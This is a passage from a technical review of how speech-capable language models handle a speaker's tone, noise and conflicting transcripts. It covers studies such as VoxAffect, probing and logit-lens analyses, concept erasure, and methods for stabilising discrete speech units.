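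Yosha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on synthetic examples without changing its speech encoder, and the model's score rose from 53.2% to 78.4%. The encoder's output must therefore already have contained information about stress that the original model had not learned to use.

### Frustrated words and frustrated voices

It can be hard to tell whether a model is responding to emotional tone or to the words. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recordings in which the two conflict, such as sad words in a happy voice. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the models' labels had an association of 0.65 with the emotion of the words and 0.08 with that of the voice. Neutral words can also make a model miss the emotion in a voice. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN,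 or Just Transcribe?* (2025), giving Qwen2.5-Omni a neutral transcript along with the emotional recording lowered its accuracy at naming the emotion from 34.0% to 19.8%.

Neither study tested whether the emotion affected the model's performance on another task. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) measured both things on the same recordings. Its dataset, VoxAffect, has 353 tasks from four benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction following. Each task comes in four versions, which combine neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice, making 1,412 clips.

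A language model wrote the frustrated wording. Before one arithmetic problem, for example, it added "can you just actually read this carefully and handle it properly this time?" A second check by the same model removed 47 of the original 400 tasks, many because the rewrite had lost information needed for the answer. In one of these, the frustrated speaker said that the options were "A through J as given" without giving them. Three reviewers then read all the remaining rewrites and had five corrected.

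Luo and colleagues varied the tone of voice by instructing the speech software to sound either calm or "strongly frustrated and impatient". They used 55 voices, but kept the same voice for all four versions of each task. Tests with a speaker-recognition model confirmed that the voice stayed the same, since the versions of a task were as similar to one another as any two tasks in the same voice.

The frustrated voice sounded milder than instructed. One emotion recogniser gave it a higher arousal score than the neutral voice in 76% of pairs, but the average difference was small, 0.548 compared with 0.512. Another recogniser gave "neutral" as its top label for 82% of the frustrated clips. Ten people listened to 15-second excerpts with neutral wording from 50 tasks. They called 56% of the excerpts in the frustrated voice and 25% of those in the neutral voice frustrated, so 65.3% of their judgments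 were correct, where guessing would give 50%.

Luo and colleagues then ran eight models on every clip twice, once to do the task and once to label the voice "neutral" or "frustrated" while ignoring the words. As a control, they used recordings of actors saying neutral sentences in a very angry voice.

| Model | Accuracy, all neutral | Change with frustrated voice (points) | Change with frustrated wording (points) | Labelled frustrated: voice only | Labelled frustrated: wording only | Labelled frustrated: acted anger |
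|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.2% | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8% | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | +3.0 | +1.0 | 1.1% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 76.5% | −0.9 | −0.1 | 1.6% | 60.2% | 95.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 71.0% | +7.7 | +2.6 | 1.7% | 64.3% | 94.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 75.1% | −2.6 | −3.9 | 0.5% | 65.7% | 100.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 64.7% | +1.0 | −0.7 | 0.0% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
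| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 31.3% | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0% | 39.9% | 72.6% |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 22.5% | −2.0 | −0.2 | 3.1% | 66.9% | 96.9% |

For seven of the eight models, the frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy. With neutral wording, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips in the frustrated voice "frustrated", although seven models gave that label to at least 73% of the acted-anger clips. With frustrated wording in a neutral voice, the models used the label for 40 to 75% of clips, despite the instruction to ignore the words. People made this mistake less often in the listening test, where frustrated wording raised their rate of "frustrated" judgments by 13 points, compared with 42 to 60 points for the models.

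"No detectable effect" does not rule out an effect of several points. Only three of the eight confidence intervals for the effect of the voice lie entirely within 5 points of zero. Doubao's interval runs from −6.3 to +0.9, so the voice may have lowered its accuracy by 6 points. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, and Luo and colleagues report such changes for only one model.

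MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the exception in the table, did better with the frustrated voice, with 36 answers changing from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since it stays significant after a correction for testing 24 effects. But tone may not be the cause, because the speech software generated each clip separately and might have pronounced some hard words more clearly in the frustrated versions. A second neutral recording of each task would have helped rule this out. The other models received the same clips and did not clearly improve, which is some evidence against this explanation.

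### Four combinations of perception and behaviour

Luo and colleagues argue that an unchanged answer counts as robust only if the model detected the frustration. They therefore classify each model twice, once for the voice and once for the wording.

| | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Frustration perceived** | Genuine robustness | Affect-driven drift |
| **Frustration not perceived** | Unperceived invariance | Unperceived sensitivity |

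A model counts as perceiving a frustrated voice if that voice raises the model's rate of "frustrated" labels by more than 10 percentage points, averaged over both kinds of wording. The same rule applies to frustrated wording, averaged over both voices. Behaviour counts as changed if accuracy rises or falls by more than 5 points and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero.

By these rules, all eight models are genuinely robust to frustrated wording. For the frustrated voice, seven show unperceived invariance and MiMo-V2.6-Flash shows unperceived sensitivity.

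Nine of the ten listeners would pass the 10-point perception threshold, and the tenth scored 8. The largest effect of the voice on any model's labels was only 3.4 points. Any perception threshold between 3.4 and about 40 points would give the same classification. The classification is slightly more sensitive to the 5-point threshold. If that threshold were below 3.9 points, Doubao's response to the wording would count as drift, and if it were above 7.7, MiMo-V2.6-Flash's response to the voice would count as invariance.

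The rule for behaviour counts a model as invariant when there is no clear evidence of change, so almost any model would look invariant in a small, noisy experiment. If a stricter rule required the whole confidence interval to lie within 5 points of zero, five models would be invariant to the wording and three to the voice, and most of the others would be undecided.

### Does an unreported tone go unperceived?

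Luo and colleagues use "perception" to mean what a model reports when asked. Several ways of asking gave the same result, which supports taking these reports at face value. They also offered two of the models five labels, including "angry" and "sad", and both still chose "neutral" or "happy" for at least 98% of the clips. The tests with acted anger show that most of the models can label a voice "angry" when the emotion is strong. Muse Spark is the exception, so its failure to report the milder emotion is less informative.

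In another test, the same two models heard both versions of a task and had to say which sounded more frustrated. They were right 50% and 53% of the time, which is close to chance. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the second clip in 94% of trials, and a bias that strong could hide an ability to tell the clips apart.

However, a model can contain information that doesn't appear in its output. Luo and colleagues tested this in the two models with public weights, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, by training a probe on each model's internal activity to distinguish frustrated from neutral voices. They measured how often the probe gave the frustrated clip of a task a higher score than the neutral clip of the same task, adjusting for clip length. Guessing would give 0.50.

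| Where the probe read the activity | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the audio encoder | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Output of the audio stage | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Middle of the language model, over the audio | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Last layer, where the answer begins | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The difference between the voices was therefore present in both encoders. It was still detectable at the point where Qwen2.5-Omni begins its answer, but the result at the same point in MiMo-Audio could be chance.

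However, a probe can succeed even if the model does not represent frustration. The frustrated voice was usually faster and slightly higher-pitched, and a probe using only 18 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness, also reached 0.67. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of the activity that these measurements and clip length could predict, probes in the middle of the language model still reached 0.66 and 0.59. So the models held information about the voice beyond those measurements, but it could still be some other trace of the speech software's "frustrated" setting. A more convincing test would train the probe on acted anger and check whether it also picked out the frustrated clips. To show that a model uses the information, researchers would also need to alter the internal activity and check whether the answer changes.

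Other studies have found similar gaps between what models encode and what they report. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad and whispered. Probes on the audio encoders identified the style 82 to 85% of the time, but the models named it correctly only 20 to 54% of the time when asked to describe the tone.

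Part of that gap comes from differences in vocabulary. Qwen2.5-Omni described a sad reading of a weather forecast as "sleepy", which counted as wrong, although sad speech is often slow and low in energy. The probe had been trained on the seven correct labels. Vocabulary can't explain Qwen2-Audio's results, because that model gave the same description to all seven styles for 31% of sentences, compared with 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

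The gap also exists without audio. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked text models which words a reader would emphasise. A probe on Qwen3.8 27B predicted the three levels of emphasis with 66.7% accuracy, but the model's own answers reached only 58.6%, or 62.0% after 500 examples. Recalibrating the answers and rephrasing the question did not close the gap.

A threshold could explain why the models in VoxAffect so rarely report the emotion in the voice. Suppose a model adds up the evidence for frustration and labels a recording "frustrated" only when the total exceeds 10. If frustrated wording adds 9 and a frustrated voice adds 3, neither is enough alone, but together they are. MiMo-V2.6-Pro fit this pattern on one chemistry question, where it applied the label "frustrated" only to the version with both frustrated wording and a frustrated voice.

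Its overall results fit too. The frustrated voice raised its rate of "frustrated" labels by 5.9 points when the wording was frustrated, but by only 0.8 points when the wording was neutral. But in the other seven models, the difference between these two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. Measuring the probability each model assigned to the word "frustrated" would be a better test, because that probability could rise without crossing the threshold.

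If a model doesn't report the tone, that is therefore good evidence that it won't mention tone, but weak evidence that it didn't detect it. The probes show that the two open models encode at least some information about the voice. Nobody outside the companies can check this for the six proprietary models, so it is more accurate to call the tone "unreported" than "unperceived".

### Does robustness require perception?

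On the ordinary engineering view, it does not matter whether a system ignores a speaker's tone or never registers it. If a user asks for the capital of France in an irritated voice and gets "Paris", the system has worked. A cascade is robust to tone because its transcript leaves the tone out. Discarding irrelevant variation early may even be the safest design, since a signal that never reaches the language model can't affect its answer.

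Luo and colleagues object that such a result doesn't show how the model would behave if it registered the tone. Developers are training models to notice how users feel, and a future version might notice the irritation and give worse answers because of it. The way a request is spoken can already affect whether some models refuse it.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because retraining can also break the kind of robustness that Luo and colleagues call genuine, and they recommend retesting every new version. Their statement that unperceived invariance "carries no information about robustness" is also too strong. A developer who observes it still knows that this model's accuracy held up, within the margin of error, for mildly frustrated voices.

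The objection is stronger for louder or angrier speech to the same model. Most of the eight models recognised acted anger, so they start to recognise the tone at some strength between the VoxAffect voice and the actors' voices. VoxAffect has no tasks spoken as angrily as the actors spoke, so it shows unchanged accuracy only for speech whose tone the models rarely report. It would be risky to assume that accuracy also stays unchanged when the tone is stronger.

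Whether listeners can hear the tone also matters when it should change the response. In *Hear2Act*, listeners could tell 92% of the time from the synthetic voice whether the user's problem was resolved, so this cue was much clearer than the frustration in VoxAffect. An assistant that misses it may carry on as if the problem were solved. Insensitivity to tone is a fault here, as it is in *StressTest*, although it helps keep an answer about France unchanged.

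Even when a model labels a clip "frustrated", it may not have detected the frustration while answering. Luo and colleagues asked for the label in a separate run with different instructions, and the probes also used activity from that run. A model may process tone differently when told to judge it than when told to solve an equation. Another weakness is that the label "genuine robustness" is based on accuracy over all the tasks, including the 25 to 60% of frustrated wordings that a model labelled "neutral". Comparing accuracy only on the clips that a model labelled "frustrated" would be more direct.

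A better experiment would use the same neutrally worded tasks, spoken in increasingly angry voices. Researchers could then find the point at which each model begins to report the anger and check whether its accuracy changes there. If accuracy stayed the same well past that point, the model would count as robust under either definition.

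## How speech becomes an answer inside the model

If a model answers "Paris" to both a calm and an irritated recording of the France question, the difference between the recordings must have stopped mattering somewhere between the waveform and the answer. In a cascade, this happens at the transcript. An end-to-end model has no such obvious point, so researchers have to look for one in its internal vectors.

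### Where a difference in sound can disappear

When two recordings sound different but have the same meaning, the encoder can remove the difference by producing nearly the same vectors for both. The adapter can remove the difference when merging or resizing those vectors. The language model's layers can also remove it as they gradually turn vectors that describe sound into vectors that describe words.

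A difference can also survive to the last layer without affecting the answer. At that layer, one vector h determines the next token. Every token v has a fixed vector w(v), and its score is the dot product w(v)·h. The model prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" when

(w(Paris) − w(Lyon))·h > 0.

If the irritated voice changes h by δ, the left side changes by (w(Paris) − w(Lyon))·δ. Even a large δ, which a probe could easily detect, leaves the preference between Paris and Lyon unchanged if it is perpendicular to w(Paris) − w(Lyon).

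Koduru and colleagues probed the later stages of several models as well as the audio encoders, and found that most of the information about speaking style survived. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe's accuracy was 82% in the encoder, 79% after the adapter and 79% in the last layer of the language model, compared with 14% for guessing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy at the same three stages was 85%, 81% and 74%. These probes read the vectors at the audio positions, so they don't measure how much information about style reaches the position where the answer begins.

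A language model's own layers can extract speech sounds without a separate encoder. Gemma-4-12B has no speech encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and passes each one to the language model through a single linear step. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) probed all 48 layers for 57 speech sounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's score rose from 0.04 at the input to 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.08 at the last layer. Pitch was easiest to read at layer 4, and the speaker's identity also became harder to read in the deeper layers. This pattern could mean that the later layers replace sounds with words, but the study didn't probe for word identity.

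### Does a model answer like its own cascade?

Billa tested the cascade equivalence hypothesis by comparing end-to-end models with cascades built on the same language model. The language models have to match because two different ones often give different answers even to written questions. Ultravox, for example, is built on Llama 3.1 8B. If its answers differ from those of a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5, the cause could be how Ultravox processes speech or the difference between Llama and Qwen.

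Billa measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like Fleiss' kappa but compares two systems. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's kappa was 0.65 with the Qwen2.5 cascade and 0.78 with a cascade that used Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the difference that seemed to come from speech processing therefore came from the language models.

Ultravox and its matched cascade had an agreement score of 0.93 on AG News, a test of sorting news stories into four topics. This means they gave the same answer for about 95% of the stories, if both used the four labels equally often. Their agreement was lower on the sentiment of film reviews, at 0.75. Two cascades that differed only in the size of their Whisper recogniser had agreement scores of 0.93 to 0.98 on these tasks, so Ultravox is close to a cascade on topics but less so on the other two tasks.

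Wrong answers are more informative than overall agreement, because two accurate systems often agree just by being right. When Ultravox and its matched cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong topics would give 33%, but that is a weak baseline because some wrong topics are plausible for any system. For example, both systems filed a story about iTunes selling a charity song under business instead of technology. Matched pairs also shared more wrong answers than mismatched pairs did, which is stronger evidence than the comparison with chance. In 81% of the shared errors on AG News, the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model's reasoning.

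Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85, and Billa concludes that it processes speech differently. But the two systems may not have used the same language model. Billa's cascade used Qwen2-7B, whereas Koduru and colleagues list Qwen2-Audio's language model as the older Qwen-7B. Billa also probed layer 31 of Qwen2-Audio, and Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers. A mismatch would explain why the cascade intended as a match barely improved agreement.

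Agreement fell when tone mattered, as the hypothesis predicts. Ultravox's kappa with its matched cascade was 0.52 for emotion and 0.55 for sarcasm. But access to the sound didn't make Ultravox more accurate. It named the right emotion 39.8% of the time, against 51.8% for the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5. Of the four end-to-end models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly beat that cascade at detecting sarcasm, with 68.1% against 60.0%.

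### Reading words from the middle layers

Similar answers suggest that the models work from something like a transcript. The logit lens can test this directly. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a recording and save the vector at each position after each layer.
2. Take a vector from a middle layer and apply the model's own final step, which normally turns only the last layer's vector into a score for every token.
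3. Convert the scores to probabilities and see which tokens come out on top.

If the top tokens at the audio positions are the spoken words, the model represents those words in a form close to text. Reading out these tokens needs no training, so the method can't learn to recognise words by itself, as a probe might.

In Ultravox, Billa found almost no words in the first half of the language model. The share of decoded tokens that occurred in the true transcript was 1% at layer 16, 15% at layer 24 and 34% at layer 31. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the decoded text included fragments in several languages. The two models' shares aren't directly comparable, because Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but every position in Qwen2-Audio.

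Low figures also don't prove that the words are missing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable for some text models, partly because they can represent features differently from layer to layer.

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found clearer signs of a hidden transcript. Their models learned from sentences in which some words were text and others were discrete speech units, but never from a transcription task. In the best model, the lens's top ten tokens included the current spoken word, at some layer and position, for 62% of words in synthetic speech and 72% in natural speech. Other words of similar frequency appeared much less often. A trained probe raised the figures to 88% and 89%, so the lens can miss many words that a probe detects.

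The hidden transcript forms gradually and contains errors. "Pakistan" first appeared as "pack", and "lime" became "line". When a recording stopped after "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" was already readable in the middle layers. The effect depended on training. A model that started from a text language model but was not trained on mixed sentences had the right word in its top ten only 4% of the time.

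Billa also tested whether the text visible through the lens was enough to produce Ultravox's answers. Billa gave the words decoded at layer 31 to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B as if they were a transcript. On news topics, this copy scored 88.1%, slightly above Ultravox's 86.7%. On sentiment, it scored 51.3%, close to guessing, while Ultravox scored 84.2%, so Ultravox must use more information than the lens reveals. A few surviving keywords can identify a sports story even when the decoded text is missing a word like "not", whose loss can reverse the meaning of a review.

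### Erasing the words

A readable transcript could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Billa removed information about the words from the vectors and checked whether the answers suffered. The method, *LEACE* (2023), edits the vectors as little as possible while making a chosen label impossible for any linear classifier to predict. Suppose the label is the first word of the transcript:

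1. Collect vectors from one layer, each with its label, and calculate their overall mean.
2. Subtract the mean and rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
3. Find the directions in which the vectors correlate with the label.
4. Undo the rescaling for the part of each vector that lies in those directions, and subtract that part from the original vector.

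In symbols, the edited vector is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the mean, W does the whitening, P keeps only the directions correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. After the edit, the vectors for every label have the same average. A linear classifier can then do no better than ignoring the vector, though a nonlinear one might still recover the label.

Billa applied such edits at nine layers at once. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 25% for topics and 50% for sentiment.

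| Information erased | Ultravox, topics | Ultravox, sentiment | Qwen2-Audio, topics | Qwen2-Audio, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| First word of the transcript | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Characters at each moment | 9.0 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Number of times each character occurs | 5.9 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 35.5 |
| Pitch and loudness | 70.0 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 79.1 |
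| Random directions | 78.9 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

Erasing the first word removed 159 dimensions and reduced accuracy to zero. Removing 159 random dimensions had a much smaller effect. Billa concludes that the models need their internal text to do the tasks.

But losing the words of a review can't alone explain a score of 0%, because the model would still get about half the reviews right by guessing "positive" or "negative". At 0%, it had stopped giving usable answers. The edit also acted while the model was writing its reply, so it may have damaged the model's ability to produce text at all. Billa had to turn off the mean subtraction because it made the models collapse during generation. The random directions are also a weak control, since they may have carried much less of the model's activity than the text directions.

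A more convincing control would apply the same edit while the model answers written questions. If accuracy fell to zero there too, the experiment would show that language models depend on their text directions, but nothing specific about speech. The matched wrong answers and the lens are better evidence for a hidden transcript than the erasure.

### Why a hidden transcript doesn't protect against noise

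Noise can harm end-to-end models more than cascades, so the two do not behave alike in every respect. Billa added a babble of other voices to recordings in two synthetic voices. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, where the babble is as powerful as the speech, the cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the text-sufficient tasks. The end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions.

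In noise, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4% to 80.2% on sentiment, while the cascade lost only 2.6 points. Gemini led the cascade by 2.0 points in quiet but trailed it by 5.6 points in noise. No one could have predicted this reversal from a test with clean speech.

One likely reason is that a recogniser has to choose a word. Suppose it gives "France" a probability of 90% in quiet but only 60% in noise, with the other 40% going to "friends". The transcript contains "France" both times, so the language model receives the same input. An end-to-end model never has to make this choice, so its vector can move part of the way towards "friends", and every later layer then works with the altered vector.

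Choosing a single word can also cause errors. If "friends" has a probability of 55%, the cascade discards "France" completely, while an end-to-end model may keep enough evidence for "France" to answer correctly. This could help explain the opposite result in *DUPAR*, where searching from the audio held up better in noise than searching from a transcript.

Training is another possible reason. Billa credits Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings for the cascade's resistance to noise. However, Qwen2-Audio also uses Whisper's encoder, so its extra losses must have another cause, such as the lack of Whisper's decoder or too little noisy speech in the training of its adapter and language model.

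The noise test supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that cascades outperform end-to-end models in noise. The cascade whose losses are quoted here used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that none of the end-to-end models contains. Part of its advantage could therefore come from a language model that handles garbled words better. Billa expects other modern recognisers to do as well as Whisper but tested only Whisper. The test also covered only one kind of noise, and newer versions have since replaced the models in the paper, which dates from February 2026.

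### Tone that reaches the model but not the answer

Noise can change which words a model recovers, but a change of tone usually doesn't. Pitch and loudness could still be read from Ultravox's last layer, but removing them in Billa's erasure experiment lowered its accuracy at naming emotions by only 3.1 points. Ultravox apparently made little use of them, even for this task.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, examined this kind of gap in four models. They used recordings in which the same speaker said the same or nearly the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. They first trained probes on what each model's adapter passed to the language model, then applied the logit lens at the position where the answer begins. Finally, they checked the answers themselves under three conditions:

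- the transcript alone
- the transcript with a written note of the tone
- the recording

Suppose a model correctly identifies 10% of the questions from the transcript alone, 90% with the note and 34% from the recording. The note adds 80 percentage points and the recording adds 24, or 30% of the note's gain. The table shows this share for each model. Peng and Nuchged left out one result because DeSTA2.5-Audio had been trained on the CREMA-D recordings.

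| Model | Question or statement | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | – | 59% |

Peng and Nuchged found that in seven of the eleven combinations, the right category could be read with the lens, but the models' answers reflected it only partly or not at all. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every recording, even though its internal activity separated questions from statements perfectly. The evidence on questions is weaker for the other three models, where a probe recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 of the 1 bit needed to tell questions from statements, with wide margins of error.

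They then changed the internal activity to see whether the answers would follow. To make a model more likely to answer "angry", they averaged its vectors for angry recordings and for neutral ones, took the difference d, and added a multiple of it to the vector h at the answer position:

h′ = h + αd.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised the share of angry recordings labelled "angry" from 37% to 100% at α = 2. A second experiment, called activation patching, replaced the whole vector with the one from a recording of the same words in the opposite tone. In every model, the patch moved the answer probabilities towards the tone of the recording that supplied the vector.

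These edits show that the late layers can affect the answer. This is not very surprising, because Peng and Nuchged chose the layer where words such as "angry" were easiest to read through the model's own output step, and pushing a vector towards "angry" there should make that answer more likely. Strong edits also made models label some neutral recordings "angry", so the edits biased the answer instead of restoring the model's ability to tell the tones apart.

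Phi-4-Multimodal is the exception, because it appears to lose much of the speaker's emotion before the language model receives it. On the VESUS emotions, a probe reached no more than 52% accuracy at any layer of its encoder, compared with about 70% after the adapter in the other three models. Phi-4's adapter did pass on the difference between questions and statements, which a probe identified 79% of the time. If Phi-4's answers stay the same when the speaker sounds angry, the loss of emotion may be part of the reason, whereas in Audio Flamingo 3 the emotion usually reaches the language model.

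Phi-4 loses only part of the emotional information in speech. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, trained a probe on Phi-4's activations at the position where it begins its answer. The probe identified the CREMA-D emotion 72.2% of the time, while Phi-4's own answers were right 27.9% of the time. So a good deal of emotional information reaches the language model, at least when actors express it clearly.

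That study covered five systems and two sets of recordings. On average, the probe was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the answers. Part of the gap arose because the systems generally tended to choose certain labels. Adjusting the scores so that each label was equally likely overall improved the answers in all ten combinations of system and recording set. But when the researchers transplanted other information about emotion from one recording to another, the answer usually stayed the same. This is the case in which δ is easy to detect but hardly affects the choice between answers.

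Some models do use tone when asked about it. Koduru and colleagues measured how strongly each model's descriptions of tone were associated with the words and with the speaking style. The words accounted for 98% of the combined association in Qwen2-Audio but 27% in Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni also correctly identified 94% of whispers. The researchers attribute its greater use of speaking style to its training to produce speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their language models and other training.

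A model can also fail to report a feature simply because it doesn't carry out the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that a probe on Qwen2-Audio's language model rated the emphasis on each word with 74.4% accuracy, while the version trained to follow instructions reached 39.2% when asked. It did slightly better without the recording, at 43.1%. In free answers, it mostly repeated the words without rating them, so it seems to have failed at the task itself.

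### When the recording and the text disagree

Models also give speech less weight than writing when the two conflict. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) paired 57,602 recordings in eight languages with transcripts that had one detail changed. For example, a recording might mention three cats and its transcript five. The models had to choose between the two versions, and were told that the transcript might be wrong and that they should answer from what they heard.

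| Model | Followed the wrong transcript | Correct with the recording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 23.2% | 92.7% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 77.9% |

Mishearing explains some of these errors, but not most of Gemini's or GPT-4o's. When Billa replaced the recording with Whisper's transcript and kept the same warning, Gemini followed the wrong text only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. This comparison slightly favours the written version, because it leaves out the 7% of items in which Whisper got the crucial detail wrong. Even so, the same information influenced the models much less as sound than as text.

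In English and Japanese, Gemini followed the wrong transcript 19.0% of the time with the standard warning, but only 3.8% of the time when the prompt called the transcript deliberately corrupted. Asking Gemini to transcribe the recording first raised the rate to 33.0%. Transcribing should have lowered the rate if the only problem were recovering the words.

Billa also fine-tuned parts of Ultravox on conflicting examples, then tested it on other kinds of conflict. Training the language model lowered how often Ultravox followed the text from 49.4% to 25.5%, while training only the adapter raised it to 75.9%. Billa therefore concludes that the weighing of the two sources happens mainly in the language model. Both versions also became much worse at answering from the recording alone, with accuracy falling from 80.1% to about 55%, so neither kind of training affected only the weighing.

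This preference for writing is another reason why a model can look stable in tests that put written text beside the recording.

### Which changes get through

A model's reliance on words can explain why its factual answer stays the same when the speaker's tone changes. An irritated voice may alter the vectors in every layer, but if "capital" and "France" can still be read from them, the part of the vectors that determines the answer barely changes. The results for frustrated voices in VoxAffect fit this explanation, since the two open models contained traces of the voice but their accuracy hardly changed.

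The same reliance makes a model vulnerable to changes that damage the words. If noise or repeated sounds lead the model to form the wrong word internally, as in the "Tahoe" example, the language model reasons from that word as it would from a wrong transcript.

However, the middle layers may use more than the words. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) compared a model's internal activity when given a recording with its activity when given its own emotion-free caption of that recording. With the recording, the activity showed signs of the sound's source, the speaker's role or the emotion that were missing with the caption, and the model answered correctly more often. A change of tone could therefore affect some models' answers even when the words stay the same.

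The evidence for this account comes from separate experiments on different models, and most of the work on tone asked models to name the tone rather than answer a factual question. A direct test would use pairs of recordings of the same question, such as a clear one and a noisy one, that get different answers. Researchers could copy the vectors from the clear run into the noisy run, one layer at a time, to find where the right answer returns. Repeating this with calm and irritated recordings would show whether tone, in the rare cases where it changes the answer, also does so by changing the words the model recovers.

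## Training and inference methods that make answers more stable

If a change of sound alters an answer because it alters the language model's input, developers can try to keep that input stable. Progress is easiest to measure in models that convert speech into discrete units, because a program can count how many units change.

### Counting changed units

Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, introduced a measure called unit edit distance. It works as follows:

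1. Convert the original and the altered recording into units.
2. Merge consecutive repeats in both sequences.
3. Count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other.
4. Divide by the length of the original, then combine the results over all recordings.

Suppose an encoder produces one unit every 20 milliseconds, and ten units cover part of the word "France". Slowing the recording down might have this effect:

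- Original: 7 7 12 12 12 40 40 5 5 33, which merges to 7 12 40 5 33
- Slowed: 7 7 7 12 12 12 41 40 40 5 5 30, which merges to 7 12 41 40 5 30

Merging removes most of the effect of the slowing, but two edits remain because 41 was added and 33 became 30. The paper's formula divides the number of edits by the number of units before merging, which gives 0.2, usually multiplied by 100 and reported as 20. Dividing by the merged length would give 40, so scores are comparable only between studies that use the same divisor.

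A score of 0 isn't always good. A system that produced unit 7 for every sound would score 0 on any alteration, but no language model could recover words from its output.

Gat and colleagues tested units made by ordinary clustering of vectors from the HuBERT encoder. They changed the speed by up to 20% and the pitch by up to four semitones, simulated echoing rooms, and added noise at 5 to 15 decibels. None of this changes what the speaker said, yet with 500 units, the distances between the original and altered unit sequences ranged from 36.5 for noise to 58.9 for pitch shifts. With 50 units, the distances fell to between 28 and 44, probably because fewer clusters leave fewer boundaries for a vector to cross.

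To make the units steadier, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a small new network to choose the units. The clean recording goes through the encoder and the old clustering, which gives a target sequence with the repeats merged. The altered recording goes through the same encoder and then the new network, which assigns a probability to every unit at each time step. A slowed recording has more time steps than the original, so the two can't be compared step by step. The training objective, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), instead adds up the probabilities of all the ways of aligning the network's output with the target, and training raises that total. Training took a few hours on one graphics processor, and repeating the process with the new network as the teacher helped a little more.

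*DC-Spin* (Chang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) uses only changes of speaker to train its encoder. A program alters the pitch and resonances of each training recording so that it sounds like a different person, and the encoder learns to predict the units of each version from the other. A second, larger set of units, used only in training, helps the encoder capture finer phonetic detail. The best version also had more pre-training and was trained to recognise phonemes.

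The table gives unit edit distances with 500 units.

| Alteration | Ordinary clustering | CTC training, repeated | DC-Spin, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36.5 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| Time-stretching | 50.6 | 36.5 | 21.6 |
| Reverberation | 39.7 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Pitch shift | 58.9 | 40.8 | 24.1 |

The first two columns come from Gat and colleagues. The comparison published by Chang and colleagues lists the same numbers under the wrong headings, so ordinary clustering appears to score 50.6 for noise and 58.9 for time-stretching. The mistake makes their own pitch-shift results look worse. They were surprised that their units were less robust to pitch shifts than to other changes, but pitch shifts are the hardest of the four changes for every method in the table.

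Training on one kind of change can evidently help with others. DC-Spin's own training changed only the speaker, but the model still scored 22.0 for noise without the extra pre-training and phoneme training.

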